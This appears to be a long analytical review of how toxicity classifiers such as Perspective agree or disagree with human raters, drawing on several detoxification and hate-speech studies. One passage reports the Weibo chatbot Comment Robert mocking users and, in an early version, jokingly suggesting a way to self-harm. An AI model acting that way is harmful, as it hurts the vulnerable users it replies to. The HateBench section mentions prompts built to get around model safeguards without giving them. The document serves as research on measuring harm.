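As detoxification became stronger, average human ratings fell along with average Perspective scores. Welbl and colleagues describe the relation as "direct and largely monotonic", meaning that model versions with lower scores nearly always had lower human ratings. Most of the texts in these averages had low scores, so the raters probably also found fewer toxic texts among the low-scoring ones. Removing only high-scoring outputs could hardly have lowered the human average so steadily.

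Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, the average Perspective score stayed around 0.85 in every version of the model, but the average human rating fell as detoxification became stronger and ended up near zero, as Welbl and colleagues show in a summary on DeepMind's website. They used the score of the continuation alone, so toxic prompts can't explain the result. In the strongly detoxified versions, most of the texts that Perspective scored as likely toxic were false positives.

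For two versions, Welbl and colleagues also calculated the Spearman correlation between human ratings and Perspective scores within each band.

| Version and prompts | Below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, toxic prompts | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Training filter at 0.05, toxic prompts | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Standard, non-toxic prompts | 0.28 | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
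| Training filter at 0.05, non-toxic prompts | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.14 | −0.33 |

For the filtered model, the correlation in the lowest band was 0.59 on toxic prompts and 0.38 on non-toxic ones. In the highest band, it was 0.13 on toxic prompts and −0.33 on non-toxic ones, where texts with higher scores tended to get milder human ratings. These results contradict the common interpretation that people and classifiers disagree most on low-scoring text.

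Detoxification can't be the only cause of the weak correlations at high scores. On non-toxic prompts, the standard model's correlations were already zero or slightly negative in every band above 0.25. The correlations changed most on toxic prompts, falling from 0.65 to 0.13 in the highest band after detoxification.

The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, but we can estimate them roughly by assuming that a quarter of the texts in each band came from toxic prompts. The correlation of −0.33 would be based on about 34 texts, with a 95% interval from −0.60 to 0.01. The correlation of 0.13 would be based on about 11 texts, with an interval from −0.51 to 0.68. The difference between the lowest and highest bands is too large to be plausibly due to chance on non-toxic prompts, but it could be due to chance on toxic prompts.

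If people find nearly every text in a band harmless, their ratings hardly vary, which also lowers the correlation. The average ratings are therefore stronger evidence of false positives than the correlations are. The correlation of 0.59 in the lowest band shows only that people and Perspective ranked the texts similarly, not that all of them were harmless. About 105 texts per version are also too few to rule out an occasional toxic one.

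### Perspective and BERT compared

Welbl and colleagues also calculated correlations over the whole scale, for both Perspective and the BERT classifier that they used as the output filter.

| Version | Perspective and people | BERT and people |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Training filter at 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Training filter at 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
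| Steering | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Output filter | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Training filter at 0.05 and output filter | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| All three | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Perspective's correlation with human ratings was only 0.17 with both filters but returned to 0.49 when steering was added, so stronger detoxification doesn't always weaken the correlation. One possible reason is that the sample for all three methods combined contained only three texts from the highest band, which left few false positives to lower the correlation. Welbl and colleagues also removed very repetitive texts from the steered versions before rating, which may have made the rest easier to judge.

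BERT's scores matched the human ratings better than Perspective's in seven of the eight versions. This is surprising for the versions with the output filter, because the filter had already removed the outputs that BERT scored as toxic, which would be expected to make its remaining scores less informative than Perspective's. With the output filter alone, BERT's correlation with the human ratings was 0.62, slightly higher than for the standard model. The very low correlation of 0.17 may therefore reflect a weakness of Perspective more than of toxicity classifiers in general. The training documents for the filtered models were also selected using Perspective, so its scores were not a fully independent measure of those models' output.

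### Why harmless outputs got high scores

As toxic text becomes rarer, false positives make up a growing share of what Perspective flags, which is what the base-rate formula predicts. How much that share grows depends on which mistakes the classifier makes.

Some of the mistakes look random. The model with the training filter at 0.05 and the output filter wrote a description of a Belgian-style ale and a passage on salmon production that each scored 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons that scored 0.95. A review of music software scored 0.81, perhaps because the product is called Idiot B+. The ale and salmon texts have no obvious trigger, and Welbl and colleagues don't suggest one.

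Other mistakes tend to involve text that mentions identity groups. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the standard model's outputs, but in 4.1% of those flagged as toxic (scoring above 0.5). For the model with the training filter at 0.05, it appeared in 30.2% of flagged outputs. The word "muslim" appeared in 3.9% of the standard model's flagged outputs and 11.7% of the filtered model's. One flagged text, which scored 0.80, recommended a city for "a gay and lesbian weekend break".

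The increase could occur even if the filtered model wrote about gay people no more often than the standard model. Suppose the standard model produces 1,000 flagged outputs, and 41 of them contain the word. If filtering removes 864 of the others and none of the 41, the word appears in 41 of the remaining 136 flagged outputs, or 30%. Suppressing the word is then one of the easiest ways for a developer to lower the score further.

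Some of these outputs were toxic, however, so a filter that ignored identity terms would let some real abuse through. One of the paper's authors read 50 random continuations from the flagged texts and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% unclear and 34% toxic. The share of false positives could therefore be between 32% and 66%, depending on the unclear cases. This was one person's reading of a small sample, and it supports a weaker claim than the ratings of texts above 0.75 do.

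### Text by and about minorities

If a classifier's mistakes mainly affect certain groups, a model trained or filtered with it may treat those groups worse. Welbl and colleagues tested this with tweets in African-American English and in what they call White-Aligned English, sorted by a statistical estimate of the writer's background. Perspective gave the African-American English tweets an average score of 0.36 and the White-Aligned English tweets an average of 0.26.

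DeepMind's researchers then used the tweets as prompts. The standard model's Probability of Toxicity was 0.72 after tweets in African-American English and 0.59 after tweets in White-Aligned English. For the model with the training filter at 0.05, it was 0.22 and 0.14. The human ratings showed no such gap. The standard model's average rating was 0.11 for African-American English and 0.10 for White-Aligned English, and the filtered model's was 0.02 and 0.04.

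This comparison suggests that Perspective exaggerated the difference between the dialects, but it doesn't prove it. The standard errors range from 0.02 to 0.04, so for the standard model, a true difference of 0.10 would be compatible with the ratings. The automatic measure also uses the worst of 25 continuations, while the human figure is an average, so a real difference in rare outputs could appear in the automatic measure but not in the human one.

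Welbl and colleagues measured the filtered models' loss to find out what filtering had made them worse at predicting. A model's loss is higher when it predicts the next token of a text less well. With the training filter at 0.05, the loss rose by 7% on documents with toxicity scores below 0.1 and by 34% on those that scored 0.5 or more. Overall, the model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third its size, with 417 million parameters.

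Filtering raised loss more on some kinds of text than on others. The standard model had almost the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about actresses (3.414) as on those about male actors (3.412), but the filtered models had higher loss on the sentences about actresses. Among texts about four American ethnic groups, the standard model had its lowest loss on those about Hispanic Americans, but filtering raised loss most on these. The standard model already had higher loss on tweets in African-American English (5.53) than on those in White-Aligned English (4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

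*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) attributes such failures to spurious correlations in toxicity datasets. A word like "gay" appears unusually often in toxic comments, so a classifier can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. Filtering training data with that classifier then removes friendly and neutral texts about gay people along with the abuse.

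Loss can also miss this kind of harm. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can't raise the loss per token of a text with n tokens by more than

−ln(ε) / n

If a filter rejects all but one in 100 million texts about actresses, −ln(ε) is 18.4, so the average loss per token rises by at most 0.18 on a text of 100 tokens and 0.02 on one of 1,000. The model would almost never write about actresses, yet its loss would hardly change. A large gap in loss between groups is therefore evidence of bias, but a model can still be biased when the gap is small.

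### What Welbl and colleagues concluded

Welbl and colleagues found that detoxification worked, by their own ratings. But once scores are close to zero, they consider it unclear whether a further drop in high-scoring outputs would mean less toxicity as people judge it, or only more of the side effects. The summary on DeepMind's website describes a possible "exhaustion point" for automatic metrics and calls for harder benchmarks and more human judgment.

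The evidence for this doubt is weakest for the version with all three methods, where it matters most, because the highest band contained only three texts. Even if the raters had found all three harmless, up to 71% of such outputs could still have been toxic, based on the 95% interval. The case for false positives rests on the trend across all the versions, which is much harder to dismiss than the result for any single version.

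All the ratings also came from one pool of contractors, who may share standards that other readers don't. The texts were in English and short, and length affected the results. For the standard model on toxic prompts, Perspective's scores correlated poorly with human ratings when the continuation had fewer than 50 words. The usual test uses even shorter continuations, of 20 tokens. The model also only continued text, whereas a current chatbot can refuse, so the chatbot outputs that still score high may be of a different kind.

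### Later studies on newer models

A year later, a team led by the chip company NVIDIA published the closest replication, *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*. Wang, Ping and colleagues adapted Welbl and colleagues' instructions and tested 19 versions of models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters. Each version generated 25 continuations for each of 300 prompts. For each prompt, raters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk read the continuation with the highest Perspective score. In total, 187 people rated 5,700 texts. The Pearson correlation between the versions' average human ratings and average Perspective scores was 0.97.

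This strongly supports the finding on averages, especially because the raters read only each prompt's highest-scoring text. It doesn't test the breakdown at high scores, because even the lowest-scoring version had a Probability of Toxicity of 40% on toxic prompts, compared with 8% in the DeepMind study. Averages also hide disagreement about individual texts. If human ratings typically differ from the scores by 0.3 in either direction, the average over 300 texts will be off by only about 0.02.

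Wang and colleagues only partly confirm the earlier results on side effects. Their method made the model slightly worse at predicting text about actors and actresses, with no noticeable difference between the two. Predictions again worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, but the relative difference was small. Perplexity (a measure derived from loss) rose by about 10% for that text, compared with 9% for text about European Americans.

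*Whispering Experts* (2024) tested a method that dampens the neurons most active on toxic text. It covers seven models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B. Five raters compared each pair of continuations, one from the original model and one from the treated model, for 100 prompts per model. On average, the treated model's text was less toxic in 35% of pairs, more toxic in 14% and equally toxic in 51%. It was also less coherent in 32% of pairs and more coherent in 14%.

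For GPT-2, the treated text won 28 comparisons and the original won 23, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper marks the result as statistically significant, but its test only checks whether the three possible answers were equally common, and the 49 ties are enough to show that they weren't. For Falcon 7B, the improvement is clear, at 44 to 10. Welbl and colleagues had warned that such comparisons can give weight to minor differences between two harmless texts. A model can therefore win many pairs without producing fewer texts that anyone would call toxic.

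*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a more recent model, Llama 3 8B, adjusting selected parts of it while it writes. Two raters, who didn't know which version had written which text, judged a sample of 60 outputs. Their average toxicity rating fell by 23%, from 0.240 to 0.184, and Detoxify's scores, averaged over the same three datasets, fell by 26%. The match is encouraging, but if each version contributed 60 texts, the drop in human ratings amounts to a change in about three texts, and the raters disagreed on about eight. The Detoxify averages after the adjustment, from 0.18 to 0.36, are also well above the range in which DeepMind found its false positives.

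None of these three studies reports human ratings by score band, so the evidence that high scores become unreliable after strong detoxification still comes from DeepMind's 2021 model.

A low toxicity score can also mislead when a model's replies are meaningless. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) edited the parameters of several open models to stop them from answering harmful requests. Unsafe replies nearly disappeared, but many of the new replies were just a repeated word, such as "Car. Car. Car. Car", which a safety classifier rates as safe. People rating only toxicity would not catch this either, because the repeated words are not offensive. Welbl and colleagues also asked their raters about grammar, sense and consistency with the prompt, and found no strong differences between the detoxified versions and the standard model.

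## News transcripts and other low-scoring text that people judge harmful

DeepMind's raters disagreed with Perspective mostly about harmless text that scored high. Harmful text that scores low is harder to study because people have to read a lot of material that the classifier passed. The most detailed study of this error, *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021), compared Perspective's scores with human ratings of three American television news programmes. Hede and colleagues made the comparison because political scientists had begun using such tools to measure the tone of public debate, and nobody had validated that use.

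### Three programmes, two rankings

Hede and colleagues studied transcripts of three programmes, which they describe as left of centre (*PBS NewsHour*), strongly left (MSNBC's *The Rachel Maddow Show*) and strongly right (Fox News's *Hannity*). They used the 17 days in February 2019 for which they had transcripts of all three, 51 transcripts in total.

One student assistant read each transcript and marked the speaker turns that seemed notably uncivil or civil. An assistant then chose a snippet of about 200 words, or roughly a minute of airtime, around each marked turn, and the team added other snippets at random. Of the 219 snippets, 105 contained an uncivil turn, 66 a civil one, and 48 were chosen at random.

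Two other students rated each snippet without knowing why it was in the set. They rated its tone on four ten-point scales: polite to rude, friendly to hostile, cooperative to quarrelsome, and calm to agitated. Hede and colleagues averaged the eight answers into one rating, from 1 (most civil) to 10 (most uncivil). Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.65 to 0.86, and two raters typically differed by about one point. Agreement was good partly because most of the snippets came from passages that a reader had already found notable, and clear cases at both ends of a scale raise the correlation.

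Perspective's scores didn't distinguish levels of incivility when human ratings were below six. A narrow range of ratings would by itself weaken the relation between scores and ratings, but Perspective also ranked the programmes differently than people did.

| Programme | Human rating of snippets | Perspective score of snippets | Turns per transcript that a reader marked uncivil | Turns per transcript that Perspective scored 0.5 or more |
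|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 7.09 | 0.33 | 4.53 | 6.18 |
| MSNBC | 4.97 | 0.15 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| PBS | 3.87 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 1.41 |

People rated MSNBC as less civil than PBS by 1.1 points, whereas Perspective gave PBS a slightly higher average toxicity score. Hede and colleagues call both differences statistically significant, but the 95% intervals for Perspective's snippet scores (0.12 to 0.17 for MSNBC and 0.14 to 0.19 for PBS) overlap so much that it is safer to say Perspective did not distinguish the two programmes. The reversal is clearer in the full transcripts, where Perspective flagged nearly five times as many turns on PBS as on MSNBC, while the human reader marked about four times as many on MSNBC as on PBS.

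The snippet averages don't describe the programmes as a whole, because 70% of the Fox snippets came from around an uncivil turn, but only 30% of those from MSNBC and 19% of those from PBS did. The two rankings don't differ because of how the snippets were chosen, since Perspective scored the same snippets that people rated.

### Sarcasm with a score of 0.10

Part of the explanation is that Perspective missed most of the incivility on MSNBC, which was sarcastic. In one snippet, the speaker responds to the president's idea of Fourth of July fireworks by predicting that he will soon claim to have invented baseball and rap music. People rated it 7.63, and Perspective scored it 0.10. In another, the speaker says the president doesn't read and suggests that somebody read him the Constitution (7.75 from people, 0.15 from Perspective). People gave a similar rating, 8.13, to a Fox snippet in which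 the speaker calls journalists "psychos" and "too stupid to listen", but Perspective scored it 0.80. Incivility on Fox resembled the name-calling in the online comments that Perspective was trained on.

Whether the MSNBC snippets are false negatives depends on the standard. The students judged tone, not whether the text would make someone leave a discussion, which is part of Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Mockery of an absent politician can be very rude without driving away an audience that tuned in for it. The study is therefore convincing evidence that Perspective measures incivility poorly, but weaker evidence that it misses toxicity as Jigsaw defines it. When Perspective did flag a snippet, it was usually right, since only one of the snippets that people rated civil or borderline scored above 0.5.

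### Words that raise a score slightly

The rest of the explanation is that Perspective scored harmless PBS passages too high. To find out why, Hede and colleagues tested the 2,671 transcript words that contributed most to the differences in average score between programmes. Two authors classified 65 of the words as offensive. The team then put each word into five neutral sentences, such as "We wrote WORD on the page", and scored the sentences with Perspective.

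Some inoffensive words, including "gay", "Muslim", "women", "killed" and "brain", raised the toxicity score of at least one of the sentences to 0.5 or more. Hede and colleagues call these words error triggers. Jigsaw had already modified Perspective to stop it from treating identity terms as toxic, so the correction had only partly worked.

A much larger group of words had a weaker effect. As a baseline, Hede and colleagues used 742 common words from low-scoring passages. Sentences containing these words averaged 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The paper defines a sub-error word as an inoffensive word whose five sentences all score below 0.5 but average more than two standard deviations above the baseline, or above about 0.11. It lists 325 of them, many of which are ordinary news vocabulary, such as "president", "police", "Republicans", "China" and "children". The list also includes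 "you", "she", "eggs" and "welcome". Hede and colleagues suggest that Perspective learned to associate "you" and "she" with toxicity because "you" is common in abuse aimed at other commenters and "she" is common in abuse about women.

A shift from 0.09 to 0.12 makes no difference to a moderator who reviews comments that score above 0.7, but it can matter a great deal to someone who compares averages. In an invented example, programmes A and B have 100 segments each. Nobody insults anyone in A, but 60 segments contain a word that raises their score from 0.10 to 0.14, and the other 40 score 0.10. B has two segments of open abuse that score 0.80, and its other 98 segments score 0.10. A has the higher average score, 0.124 compared with 0.114 for B.

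- The average for A is (60 × 0.14 + 40 × 0.10) / 100 = 0.124.
- The average for B is (2 × 0.80 + 98 × 0.10) / 100 = 0.114.

The moderator correctly finds only the two abusive segments, both in B. The researcher who compares averages wrongly concludes that A is the more toxic programme. More data, even 10,000 segments from each programme, would only make the researcher more confident in this conclusion, because these errors all raise the score and so don't cancel out.

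On PBS, 1,708 segments contained at least one sub-error word, compared with 723 on MSNBC. Hede and colleagues see this as one reason for Perspective's ranking. They are probably right, but they don't divide these counts by the number of segments in each programme, and a programme with more speakers and shorter turns would have a higher count anyway. They also measured the words' effect in sentences of about six words, and a single word presumably matters less in a 200-word snippet.

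PBS also quoted more offensive language than MSNBC, usually for good reason. In one segment, a teacher from a school where there had been a shooting calls arming teachers the "stupidest thing" she has ever heard. In another, a woman describes the man who sexually abused her as disgusting.

A classifier's errors can differ between sources, which can make comparisons of average scores misleading. In the news study, the same classifier scored all three programmes, but its errors differed because the programmes used different vocabulary and were rude in different ways. Researchers often defend average scores by arguing that errors affect every source equally. *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026), which uses Perspective's continuous scores to compare political posts on Truth Social and Reddit, argues that the comparison remains valid because the platforms share any systematic bias. But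 two platforms with different users and favourite topics could easily have the same problem as the news programmes.

*Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) measures incivility mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and uses average Perspective scores only as a check. The upward trend over time disappeared when incivility was measured with Perspective (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.97 to 1.03). The paper attributes this to Jigsaw's retraining of Perspective and to Perspective's weakness in languages other than English. That may be right, but the averages can't show whether Perspective missed a real rise or GPT-4.1 overstated one.

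### Subtle harms in 28 languages

A low score is a false negative only if people recognise the harm with some consistency. The evidence on this comes mainly from *RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2025), a multilingual extension of RealToxicityPrompts. *RTP-LX* started with 1,000 of the English prompts. For each of the other languages, a professional translator adapted them, replacing American references with local ones where necessary.

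For most languages, *RTP-LX* includes 50 to 100 additional prompts that are specific to the culture, hard to translate and free of profanity. In Thailand, for instance, even a neutral question about what a monarch does can lead to an answer that offends some readers. The dataset also contains harmless continuations written by the translators and toxic ones generated by GPT-4. The paper covers 28 languages if the two Chinese scripts are counted separately, and Microsoft's *RTP-LX* page now lists 38.

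Three annotators per language rated the texts for overall toxicity on a five-point scale and for seven specific harms on three-point scales. One of these harms is microaggression, which the guidelines describe as subtle content that isn't explicitly harmful, including positive stereotypes. Their example is a remark that a class with many Asian students will be graded more harshly. The annotators' average weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.62. Agreement was about as high for the subtle harms as for the obvious ones, so judgments of microaggression reflect more than personal taste. The annotators had detailed guidelines and a shared statement of values for doubtful cases, and readers without these would probably agree less.

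A word list catches little of such text. The one the team tested covers all the languages, but it flagged only 24% of the toxic prompts and an even smaller share of the culture-specific ones.

Ten language models then rated the prompts. The models agreed fairly well with people on insults, violence and sexual content, but poorly on microaggressions, bias and identity attacks. GPT-4 Turbo came closest to human judgment, but its average kappa with the majority label was 0.22 lower than the annotators' kappa with each other.

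The low kappa values here could reflect false alarms as well as missed subtle harm. The models tended to choose the lowest or highest rating and skip the middle one, which is meant for harm that depends on context. Several also rated harmless text too high, and Gemma 2B did so in up to 40% of cases.

De Wynter and colleagues didn't test Perspective. The closest thing to a conventional classifier in their study was Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, which has no category for microaggressions or bias. RTP-LX therefore shows that people can recognise subtle harm with reasonable consistency, but not how often Perspective gives it a low score. Later studies that use the prompts don't necessarily measure this either. For example, *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) used RTP-LX prompts to elicit toxic text from models in 17 languages, chosen because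 Perspective supports them, and then scored the outputs with Perspective.

### Implicit toxicity in model output

The same difficulty affects tests with ToxiGen, whose toxic statements mostly express prejudice without slurs or profanity. A typical one claims that most members of a group are poor because they don't value education. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* used ToxiGen prompts to test DExperts, a method that steers GPT-2 using two other versions of it, one trained further on toxic comments and the other on non-toxic ones. At each step, DExperts favours words that the non-toxic model gives a higher probability than the toxic model does.

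The paper defines the safety rate as the share of outputs that score below 0.5 on Perspective. The rate was 100% on ordinary prompts and 98.5% on ToxiGen prompts, and the paper interprets the drop as a gap in robustness. The true gap could be much larger, because the safety rate would still have been 98.5% if a fifth of the outputs had been polite stereotypes that scored 0.2. The steering models were also trained on Jigsaw's comments, so the method and its test rely on much the same definition of toxicity.

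People have to read low-scoring outputs to find the harmful ones. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* for Comment Robert, a chatbot that the Chinese social network Weibo allows to reply uninvited to users' posts. They collected more than 4,100 exchanges from 2024 that users had submitted to an account named the "Robert Victims Alliance", and analyzed 3,946 of them. Robert's average toxicity and insult scores on Perspective were consistently low.

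The team then read a sample of exchanges, focusing on those where the user was upset but the score was low. Some replies mocked people with exaggerated praise. When users complained that someone had taken away their razor blades or tattoo needles, an early version of the bot jokingly suggested another way for them to hurt themselves. In a milder reply to a user who hoped to win concert tickets in a lottery, Robert wished that every city on the user's "music map" would be sold out.

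The concert reply is unkind only in response to that post. Perspective gives a text the same score in every context, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, and no threshold could fix that. But we can't estimate from the study how common such replies are, because the exchanges came from people who chose to publicise them, the team looked for complaints, and the paper doesn't report how many of the replies the team read were harmful. The text was also in Chinese, so some of the misses may reflect weaker performance in that language. Joking about self-harm is clearly dangerous, but it may not fit Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

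Perspective rarely misses openly hateful text written by language models. For *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had six models write about 34 identity groups, and three of the authors labelled the 7,838 usable texts as hateful or not. About 91% of the hateful texts came from prompts designed to get around the models' safeguards. Perspective's F1 score, which falls with both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect result, was 0.82 overall, but it was 0.62 on GPT-4's texts compared with 0.88 on GPT-3.5's.

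The drop came from false positives, not from a failure to recognise more sophisticated hate. Perspective classified only 46% of GPT-4's 726 harmless texts correctly and wrongly flagged the other 390 or so. Over half of these harmless texts contained profanity, often in enthusiastic praise of a group. These figures and the F1 score imply that Perspective missed only about 2% of GPT-4's hateful texts, compared with about 6% of GPT-3.5's.

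Newer models seldom write such text. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and got no hateful texts from GPT-4 Turbo or two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, even with the same prompts for evading safeguards. Mistral 7B produced 1,253 hateful texts. They say recent research suggests that the problem has shifted from explicit to implicit hate.

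Their own result doesn't rule out implicit hate in the newer models. The labels came from another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, and people checked only 100 texts per model. GPT-5-nano refused 83% of the requests, so its 100 texts probably included only about 17 real answers. If one in ten of its answers were subtly hateful, a sample of 17 answers would still have about a 17% chance of containing none.

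Fiction is a likely place to find implicit harm, since a story can repeat a stereotype without using a rude word. *StereoTales* (2026) collected 1,580 associations between social groups and other traits from stories by language models, and 247 people in Britain rated how harmful the associations were. The models' own harm ratings correlated moderately with the human ratings, at 0.64, but the models rated stereotypes about social class, age and political belief as less harmful than people did. Because people rated associations rather than whole stories, the results can't be converted into a false negative rate for a toxicity classifier.

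### Near-perfect agreement at a threshold of 0.3

*Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2024) found almost no conflict between human labels and Perspective scores. The researchers collected 57 million responses from models that answer questions about images. Before using Perspective to score them, they checked it on 50 responses, ten from each fifth of the scale. Three of the researchers, who saw only the text, labelled each response as potentially toxic or not.

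Fleiss' kappa among the three authors who served as raters was 0.88. It stayed at 0.88 when Howard and colleagues added Perspective as a fourth rater, counting scores above 0.3 as toxic. Perspective therefore agreed with the authors about as well as they agreed with each other.

The texts were easy to judge. Each responded to a request for five keywords about the personality of the person in an image. Any offence in a list of keywords is in the words themselves, with little room for sarcasm or context that changes the meaning. Sampling evenly across the scale also helped, because kappa tends to be higher when toxic and harmless texts are both common.

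The raters were colleagues on the same project and probably shared an idea of what they were looking for. *HateBench*, whose authors labelled the texts, also reports close agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, whereas DeepMind's contractors reached only 0.48. These figures come from different texts and aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

Howard and colleagues also seem to have chosen the threshold of 0.3 because it matched the labels on these same 50 texts, which makes the agreement look better than it would on new ones. They labeled a second set of 50 texts, all of which described a person as Black. On this set, kappa was 0.86 among the authors and 0.72 with Perspective included as a fourth rater. The 0.72 is an average over all pairs of raters, and half of those are pairs of authors, so kappa between Perspective and an author must have been only about 0.58. The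 disagreements that the paper describes are false positives, such as a response in which a Black policewoman mentions the gun in her holster.

If a threshold of 0.3 fitted the labels better than the usual 0.5, the authors must have judged some responses scoring between 0.3 and 0.5 to be toxic. The study provides little evidence about text scoring below 0.25, because it included only ten responses from the lowest fifth of the scale. Even if all ten were harmless, up to about 30% of such responses could still be toxic.

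### From news to model output

The finding about sub-error words is the one that applies most directly to language models, because it concerns the classifier rather than the news. The specific words may have changed, since Jigsaw retrained Perspective after 2021, but language models differ in vocabulary and in the topics they cover most, as the programmes did. For example, the differences between average scores in *TriEval* could come partly from the models' word choice, even if people would find their replies equally harmless.

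This problem affects Expected Maximum Toxicity, which uses the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations even when none of them is toxic. That score may simply belong to the continuation that mentions the police. Probability of Toxicity largely avoids the problem because it counts only scores of 0.5 or more.

The finding about sarcasm depends on how a model writes, so it applies less well to most assistants, which don't mock their users. Comment Robert mocked its users, apparently because Weibo trained it on banter from the platform. If a developer gives a chatbot a cheeky personality, or a user asks for political satire, a classifier will probably give low toxicity scores to text that some people find cruel.

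None of these studies used a random sample of low-scoring output from a current model, so they show that harmful low-scoring text exists but not how common it is. Hede and colleagues selected uncivil passages, de Wynter and colleagues deliberately assembled toxic prompts, and Robert's critics chose their own examples. DeepMind's study suggests that such text was rare in its model's output, since the average human rating fell steadily along with the scores. But its raters gave a single judgment of toxicity, under instructions that did not settle whether discriminatory political opinions were toxic, so they may have missed some of the bias and microaggressions that RTP-LX's annotators rated on separate scales.

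## How raters' beliefs changed their toxicity ratings in "Annotators with Attitudes"

Whether a polite stereotype counts as toxic may also depend on who reads it. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021; published 2022) examined who finds what kind of text toxic, and why. According to its abstract, people with racist beliefs tended to be lenient towards anti-Black language but harsher on posts in African American English. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than for the second.

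### Two studies and seven attitudes

In the first study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts. In the second, 173 Americans rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. Both groups worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where most workers are white and liberal, so Sap and colleagues screened volunteers by race and politics. About 30% of the raters in each study were conservative. Black raters made up 13% of the first group and 20% of the second.

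The first study had five posts of each kind:

- The anti-Black posts expressed prejudice without swearing, as in "I don't get government benefits just for being white".
- The posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans but not limited to them, contained no swearing or prejudice. In one, the writer jokes about spending imaginary money on a home studio.
- The vulgar posts contained swearwords but insulted no group, like a complaint that mosquito bites "fucking hurt".

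The second study had 113 anti-Black posts and 270 in African American English, and both kinds could also contain swearwords or slurs.

Raters got no definition of toxicity. They rated from 1 to 5 how "toxic/hateful/disrespectful or offensive" each post seemed to them and how much it could seem so to anyone. Sap and colleagues averaged the two answers into an offensiveness rating. Raters also judged how racist each post was, and answered questions about seven attitudes:

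- free offensive speech, the belief that nobody should restrict speech, even if it is hateful
- harm of hate speech, the belief that offensive language hurts the minorities it targets
- racist beliefs, meaning denial of racial inequality or resentment of minorities
- traditionalism, or attachment to customs, obedience and respect for elders
- language purism, the belief that there is one correct way to use English
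- empathy, the tendency to share other people's feelings and see their point of view
- altruism, an unselfish concern for others, measured by how much a person values social justice and equality.

The first study used several questions for most attitudes and the second only one for each.

### Strong associations for anti-Black posts

The table gives the significant associations from the first study. A positive number means people who scored higher on the attitude gave higher ratings. The last two rows instead give Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations.

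| Rater's attitude or identity | Anti-Black posts, offensive | Anti-Black posts, racist | African American English, racist | Vulgar posts, offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 | none | none |
| Harm of hate speech | 0.45 | 0.53 | none | none |
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 | 0.09 | none |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 | none | 0.25 |
| Language purism | −0.15 | −0.17 | none | 0.11 |
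| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 | none | none |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 | none | none |
| Conservative leaning | −0.37 | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Women compared with men (d) | 0.32 | 0.34 | none | none |
| Black compared with white (d) | 0.30 | none | none | none |

Nothing was significantly associated with how offensive people found the posts in African American English, or with how racist they found the vulgar ones.

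Racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation between raters in how racist they found the anti-Black posts (0.574² = 0.33). Part of this association may come from overlap between the attitude questions and the posts. For example, one statement on the racist beliefs scale is that minorities have gained more economically than they deserve, and one of the posts complains about government benefits. Someone who agrees with that statement is unlikely to find that post racist, so the study partly measured the same opinion twice. Raters also answered the attitude questions after rating the posts and may have adjusted their answers to match their ratings. These associations can't prove that a belief caused a rating.

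In the second study, raters with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive (−0.13) and less racist (−0.19). These are regression coefficients, so their sizes aren't comparable with the correlations in the table. Raters who saw more harm in hate speech gave higher racism ratings (0.15). But political leaning, gender and race had no significant association with ratings of anti-Black posts this time. The second study had fewer raters and only one question per attitude, so it could easily have missed weak associations.

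Ratings depended much more on the type of post than on who rated it. People rated the anti-Black posts 2.4 to 3.6 standard deviations higher than the other two types. On the five-point offensiveness scale, anti-Black posts averaged 3.85 among Black raters and 3.59 among white raters.

### Weak associations for dialect and swearing

In the first study, the association between racist beliefs and rating African American English as racist was only 0.09 (95% interval about 0.01 to 0.17), which accounts for less than 1% of the variation between raters. Sap and colleagues did not correct this result for the number of tests because they had predicted it. They had made about ten predictions for these posts (five rater characteristics and two ratings). The result's uncorrected p-value is about 0.02, so it would not pass a standard correction for ten tests, which requires a p-value below 0.005.

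Sap and colleagues expected white raters to find African American English more offensive than Black raters did, but the difference was not significant (d = 0.14). The study had only about 80 Black raters, so the 95% interval is wide, from roughly −0.09 to 0.37, and the gap could still be as large as the one for anti-Black posts.

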